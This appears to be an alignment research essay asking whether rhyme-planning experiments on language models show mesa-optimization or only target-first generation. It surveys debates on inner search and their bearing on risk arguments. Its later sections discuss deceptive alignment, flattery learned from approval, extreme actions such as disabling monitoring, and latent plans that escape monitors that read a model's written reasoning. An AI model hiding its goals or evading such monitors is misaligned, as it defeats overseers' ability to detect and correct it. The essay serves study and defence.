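Suppose, for illustration, that models that search pass a new-goal test 70% of the time, and broadly trained models that don't search pass 50% of the time. Someone who gave a 10% chance that a model searches should raise this only to about 13% after it passes. Suppose researchers also find internal values that track how well each candidate meets the new criterion, and that changing those values changes the model's choice. If 70% of searching models would show this but only 5% of the others, and the two results are independent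 given whether the model searches, the probability rises to about 69%.

Researchers could use the point-scoring prompt to look for both kinds of evidence together. They could run it with each penalty and compare the activity for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model commits to an ending. If some quantity favours "habit" under the large penalty and "rabbit" under the small one, they could copy it from one run to the other and see whether the ending switches. If the same parts of the network also produced the scores under a very different rule, such as points for short words, that would be evidence of a more general search. Researchers who train their own small model can also ensure that a rule is new to it by withholding that rule from the training data.

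## Whether a chosen target can serve as a mesa-objective

Evidence that a model searches would leave open what it is searching for. The Haiku study calls planned words such as "rabbit" goals, and the mesa-optimizer argument is about networks that pursue the wrong goal, so it is easy to assume that "rabbit" is the kind of goal the argument means. In a couplet, "goal" could refer to any of three things:

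- The target is the word the line will end on, such as "rabbit".
- The constraint is a condition that each line either meets or fails, such as rhyming with "grab it".
- The objective is a rule that ranks possible lines, for example by how well they rhyme, scan and make sense.

If T is the set of possible endings and Y the set of possible lines, then

$$t \in T, \qquad C: Y \to \{0,1\}, \qquad U: Y \to \mathbb{R}$$

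The target t is a single ending, the constraint C passes or fails each line, and the objective U gives each line a score.

Any target can be turned into an objective, for example by giving a line 1 point if it ends in "rabbit" and 0 otherwise. But this objective describes Haiku's behaviour badly. The one-word line "Rabbit" would score as well as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so something other than the target must explain why Haiku wrote the rest of the line.

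Researchers have changed a target by injecting "green" into Haiku, and a constraint by copying a different rhyme sound into Gemma 3 27B, but no experiment on rhymes has changed an objective. Injecting "green" pushes every poem toward "green", whereas changing an objective should favour different words in different poems. For example, if a model preferred endings that name physical things and researchers reversed that preference, the carrot couplet might switch from "rabbit" to "habit", and a couplet about a graveyard might switch from "stone" to "alone".

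### The target as part of a plan

In the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues use, "rabbit" belongs among the plans that a search would compare, since it describes how one possible line ends. It is also temporary. The mesa-objective in their formula depends only on the network's weights θ, while the target depends on the prompt x as well:

$$t = g_\theta(x)$$

If the first line changes, the target changes too, although the weights stay the same. Similarly, the agent in the red-door maze has the same objective in every maze, "reach something red", but heads for a different red object in each. The target "rabbit" corresponds to the red object.

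On this reading, any objective is implicit in the mapping g, and an observer can sometimes recover it. Suppose p₀ is a model's distribution over lines before fine-tuning and p is its distribution afterwards. Rearranging the formula for conditioning on success gives

$$U(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

In the earlier example, fine-tuning at β = 0.1 raised the probability of "habit" from 0.4 to 0.97. The formula recovers a difference in quality of 0.4 between the best "habit" line and the best "rabbit" line, the same difference that training rewarded. But the finished model never calculates this difference. The formula would give the same answer for a lookup table with the same probabilities, so it recovers a behavioural objective, not a mesa-objective.

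A target could still serve as an objective within one line. A chess player who wants to win may decide to capture the queen and then look for moves that do so. Similarly, if a model compared several phrases to see which led most naturally to "rabbit", then "end on rabbit" would be the objective of that small search. The risk argument needs a longer-lasting objective, but this one would disappear at the end of the line, and the next couplet would have a different one.

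### The choice of a word as a small search

The opposite reading starts with how the model picks "rabbit". If cues from the first line activate both "rabbit" and "habit" and the model picks the more active word, it is choosing among candidates ranked by activation. The ranking would follow a rule like "prefer endings that rhyme and suit the subject". That rule could apply to every couplet, so it is a much more plausible mesa-objective than "rabbit".

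This would be very little optimization. On the 2019 paper's measure, choosing between two equally likely words takes one bit. Narrowing a vocabulary of 50,000 words to 50 that rhyme takes about 10 bits, but the model may do this by association, without evaluating the other 49,950. The number of bits depends only on how far the options are narrowed, not on how the model narrows them.

This reading could make almost any network an optimizer. In its final step, every language model scores all the tokens in its vocabulary and usually picks one with a high score. An image classifier does much the same with its labels. If choosing a high-scoring option counted as search, both would be optimizers, and calling a network an optimizer would no longer be a reason to worry about it.

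A stricter standard would require the score to reflect how well a candidate turns out. A deep Q-network, a type of game-playing agent, is a borderline case. It learns to estimate the future reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its scores represent something like an objective, but it compares only single actions and does not work out their consequences. Alignment researchers have been unsure whether to call it an optimizer.

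The activity of "rabbit" in Haiku may track how good a line could lead up to that word, in which case Haiku chooses its rhyme much as a deep Q-network chooses an action. If the activity tracks only how well the word matches the first line, the choice is more like a classifier's. Nobody has tested which is true, so calling the choice a small search is defensible, but it credits Haiku with more than has been shown.

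### Planning as prediction

A related disagreement is about whether networks that seem to aim only at prediction count as mesa-optimizers. In an online exchange in 2025, one alignment researcher argued that pretraining already finds a mesa-optimizer, because the resulting model learns patterns from its context while it runs. Another preferred the term "mesa-induction" and was not convinced by evidence of planning ahead, because such planning could still be "purely epistemic". The first researcher accepted the new term, since they regarded induction as a restricted kind of optimization and had not meant to imply that the model was an agent.

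Much of this dispute is about terminology, but the point about planning is substantive. A person who writes a couplet often has an ending in mind, so a network that predicts human verse well should anticipate the ending. Its representation of "rabbit" could be a forecast of how the line will end. Because the model's own predictions become the text, the forecast also helps produce the ending it predicts.

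Suppose that a model has written "His hunger was" and that the next word is equally likely to be "like" or "a". If it writes "like", the line ends in "rabbit" 90% of the time. If it writes "a", the line ends in "rabbit" 30% of the time. Overall, 60% of lines end in "rabbit". Bayes' rule then gives the chance of "like" once the model has chosen "rabbit" as its target:

$$p(\text{like} \mid \text{rabbit}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.6} = 0.75$$

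By the same calculation, the chance of "like" is 0.125 when the target is some other word. A target-first model that picks "rabbit" 60% of the time writes "like" in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 50% of lines, the same as a model that only predicts the next word. Choosing a target first does not change the distribution of lines. A model that maximised its chance of ending on "rabbit" would write "like" every time.

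The carrot experiment doesn't distinguish prediction from pursuit of a target. In either case, a model that always takes the most likely word writes "like" when "rabbit" is the target and "a" when it isn't. Researchers could instead fix "rabbit" as the target, sample many lines, and compare them with lines that ended in "rabbit" without intervention. If "like" appeared in 75% of both groups, the model would only be writing typical "rabbit" lines. A much higher share with the fixed target would suggest that the model favours words that make the ending more certain, although a strong injection could also raise the share.

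The purely epistemic reading fits pretrained models best. After reinforcement learning, a model's choice of target also reflects what training rewarded, and its outputs are no longer just predictions of human text.

Wyeth (2025), in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction*, tested one version of the induction idea. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Wyeth generated 10,000 binary sequences from random programs and asked GPT-2 models trained on ordinary text to predict them. The GPT-2 models did far better than simple statistical models that look only at the last few digits, and almost as well as a transformer trained for the task.

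That transformer received only about a tenth of the training that Google DeepMind gave the original, so the comparison favors GPT-2. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Wyeth concluded that language models might approximate Solomonoff induction or might do something else that happens to work well. In either case, predicting binary sequences well is not evidence that a model compares plans.

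### Whether training favours search

According to the 2019 paper's compression argument, training favours simple networks, and a search procedure is a simple way to produce complicated behaviour. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that this confuses a short program with an efficient one. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write. Gradient descent adjusts a network with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, so any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better direct response.

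An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is very short, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network with 50 layers could not run it, so being short gives the program no advantage.

Vendrov defines search as evaluating several candidates before returning the best one, and treats it as a matter of degree. At the opposite extreme, a thermostat represents a desired temperature, compares it with the current one and responds to the difference, without considering alternatives. Vendrov allows that gradient descent might produce networks that represent outcomes this way. Target-first generation fits that description fairly well, since Haiku represents "rabbit" and adjusts its words accordingly. But a thermostat keeps measuring how far it is from its target, and nobody has shown that Haiku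 does.

Vendrov also expects search to be more likely in environments with few shortcuts to learn, such as randomised mazes. The Sokoban network trained in this kind of environment. Verse has many reusable patterns, so by this argument a model should learn those patterns instead of drafting and comparing lines.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that search doesn't usually mean generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones. In his example, a person with a full calendar plans a trip to a grocery store by first finding a free time, because that rules out the most options, and then picking whichever shop is nearby. They may never compare two complete plans.

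Target-first generation looks much more like search on Wentworth's account. The rhyme is usually the hardest part of a couplet to satisfy, so an efficient planner would settle the last word first and then fill in the rest. But Wentworth also requires a general-purpose search to accept a broad range of problems. Evidence from open models suggests that they use different circuits for rhymes and for articles such as "an", which counts against a single general-purpose planner.

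A model could also settle the rhyme first out of habit, without recognising that it is the hardest part. To test this, researchers could ask for a second line that must contain the word "xylophone" but can end on any word. A planner that starts with the tightest constraint should represent "xylophone" at the line break and leave the ending open, while a model with a fixed habit would still pick an ending. The model might instead have learned a separate habit for each kind of request, so researchers would have to try several unusual constraints.

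Wentworth's essay partly changed Vendrov's mind. He had not considered that a network could learn general ways to find useful shortcuts, such as temporarily ignoring some constraints to make a problem easier. He found this a strong reason to expect something like A*, a search algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide what to explore. He also accepted the argument that a search can reuse itself on smaller versions of a problem, but only for recurrent networks, which repeat the same computation. The Sokoban network is recurrent, unlike ordinary transformers. Looped transformers, which reuse their layers, may therefore be better suited to search than the models in the rhyme experiments.

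Vendrov maintained the objection to the compression argument. He argued that if training favoured short descriptions, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but that in practice performance dropped sharply after shrinking by a factor of about two. The factor-of-two figure dates from 2022. Another commenter questioned whether the compression argument implied such large reductions.

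The two also disagreed about what "search" means. Vendrov objected that a definition based on solving problems would include methods that calculate the best answer directly, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving systems of equations. *Searching for Search* argues more broadly that researchers lack a clear idea of what "search" covers, and that search algorithms are probably much more varied than the usual examples suggest.

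In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut proposed a middle position. He would count a process as deliberation if it proposes an option and evaluates it, even if the first proposal is so good that no second one is needed. The process must be one that would have rejected a bad proposal. By this standard, Haiku could deliberate about "rabbit" without drafting any other line, but only if it would have dropped the word had it been a poor choice. The model usually kept the injected "green", which was a poor choice, though a strong injection might have overwhelmed any check.

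### The risk argument without search

The middle steps of the risk argument still hold if target-first generation replaces search. Training scores only a network's outputs and does not directly determine its rule for choosing targets. Several rules can yield the same targets throughout training. For example, if every training couplet about carrots ended in the name of an animal, "choose a word that rhymes" and "choose an animal that rhymes" would be equally successful in training. The two rules would yield different words only in new poems, and the network might have learned the wrong one.

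In the last step of the argument, the network competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations. A goal-conditioned network is reliable only near the goals it was trained on, but it can be competent within that range. Haiku, for example, wrote sensible lines leading to the injected "green". If an unfamiliar prompt led the model to choose a bad target, it might pursue that target competently too.

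This possibility supports the alignment researchers who have criticised the 2019 paper for focusing on search. Some argue that it is unclear what internal search would mean in a trained neural network. Others argue that networks that don't search can also pursue unintended goals and should be included in the discussion. They point out that in a new environment, a planner with an inaccurate model of the world may fail to pursue its own objective, and an agent that doesn't plan may keep behaving as if it had an objective.

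One reply is that knowing a network's mechanism lets us predict when it will fail. If the network evaluates plans, its behaviour should go wrong where its predictions or scores do. If it only behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, we have less basis for predicting when that behaviour will stop. This is a good reason to look for search, though the 2019 footnote's doubt about whether search is necessary still applies.

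Three of the most alarming features of a mesa-optimizer depend much more on what kind of process the network runs.

**Extreme actions.** A search can select an action that almost never appears in training if that action scores highest. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance under the model's usual distribution and scores 1 point higher than every alternative. Target-first generation produces it about once in a million attempts, and best-of-1,000 returns it about 0.1% of the time. Conditioning on success at β = 0.1 raises its probability to about 2%, and full search chooses it every time.

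Target-first generation therefore adds no pressure toward extreme actions by itself. It produces typical ways of reaching its target, which are harmless when the target is "rabbit" but not when the target is extreme, such as disabling a monitoring system.

**Persistence in new situations.** Every known target in the rhyme experiments lasts for a line at most. But even if a network forms a new target for each prompt, those targets may serve the same end. For example, a model trained on user approval might favour flattering endings in thousands of otherwise unrelated poems. It would have a stable tendency without comparing any plans. To detect this, researchers would have to compare a model's targets across many prompts, which none of the couplet studies set out to do.

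A model working on a long task can also write its goal in its notes and reread it later. The goal then persists in the text even if its internal representation lasts only briefly. An overseer can read the notes, although the model might not record everything that affects its behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training in diverse enough environments could lead a network to represent the whole base objective without adopting it. To become deceptively aligned, the network would also have to infer that behaving well during training serves its own objective later.

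Target-first generation gives a network only one part of what planned deception requires, an internal representation of a later output that the text doesn't yet reveal. The network would also need an objective that extends beyond training, knowledge of how training works, and a comparison between waiting and acting now. A conditioned network might still learn to behave deceptively from examples, since human writing contains many characters who wait for the right moment to act. Its deception would then depend on recognising a familiar kind of situation, and it would probably adapt less well than a network that worked out the benefits of deception for itself.

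### Why unwritten plans may still need monitoring

Hanna and Ameisen worry that latent planning could help a model scheme, meaning work toward secret goals. Earlier researchers induced scheming in language models and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning. If a model can plan without writing anything, this method may miss the scheming. The concern applies even if the model doesn't search, since a hidden target can shape a response however the model chose it.

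The rhyme experiments give this concern limited support. They show that a model can represent an outcome and write toward it without revealing it in the text until the last word, but a model can do this without intending to hide anything. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen3, and they argue for monitoring because planning improved with model size.

A monitor would also need to establish that it had found a plan. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, although continuing the sequence requires no planning. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it could predict a later word would therefore produce many false alarms. Checking their two conditions for latent planning would avoid these but take much more work.

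Finding a target is also easier than finding an objective. Researchers can trace backwards from a particular word such as "rabbit", but a hidden goal might affect many responses without any single word revealing it. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, finding the corresponding direction in the model's activity, and tracing what activated it. They note that few researchers have tried this. The tools are also scarce for large open models, where more capable planning is most likely.
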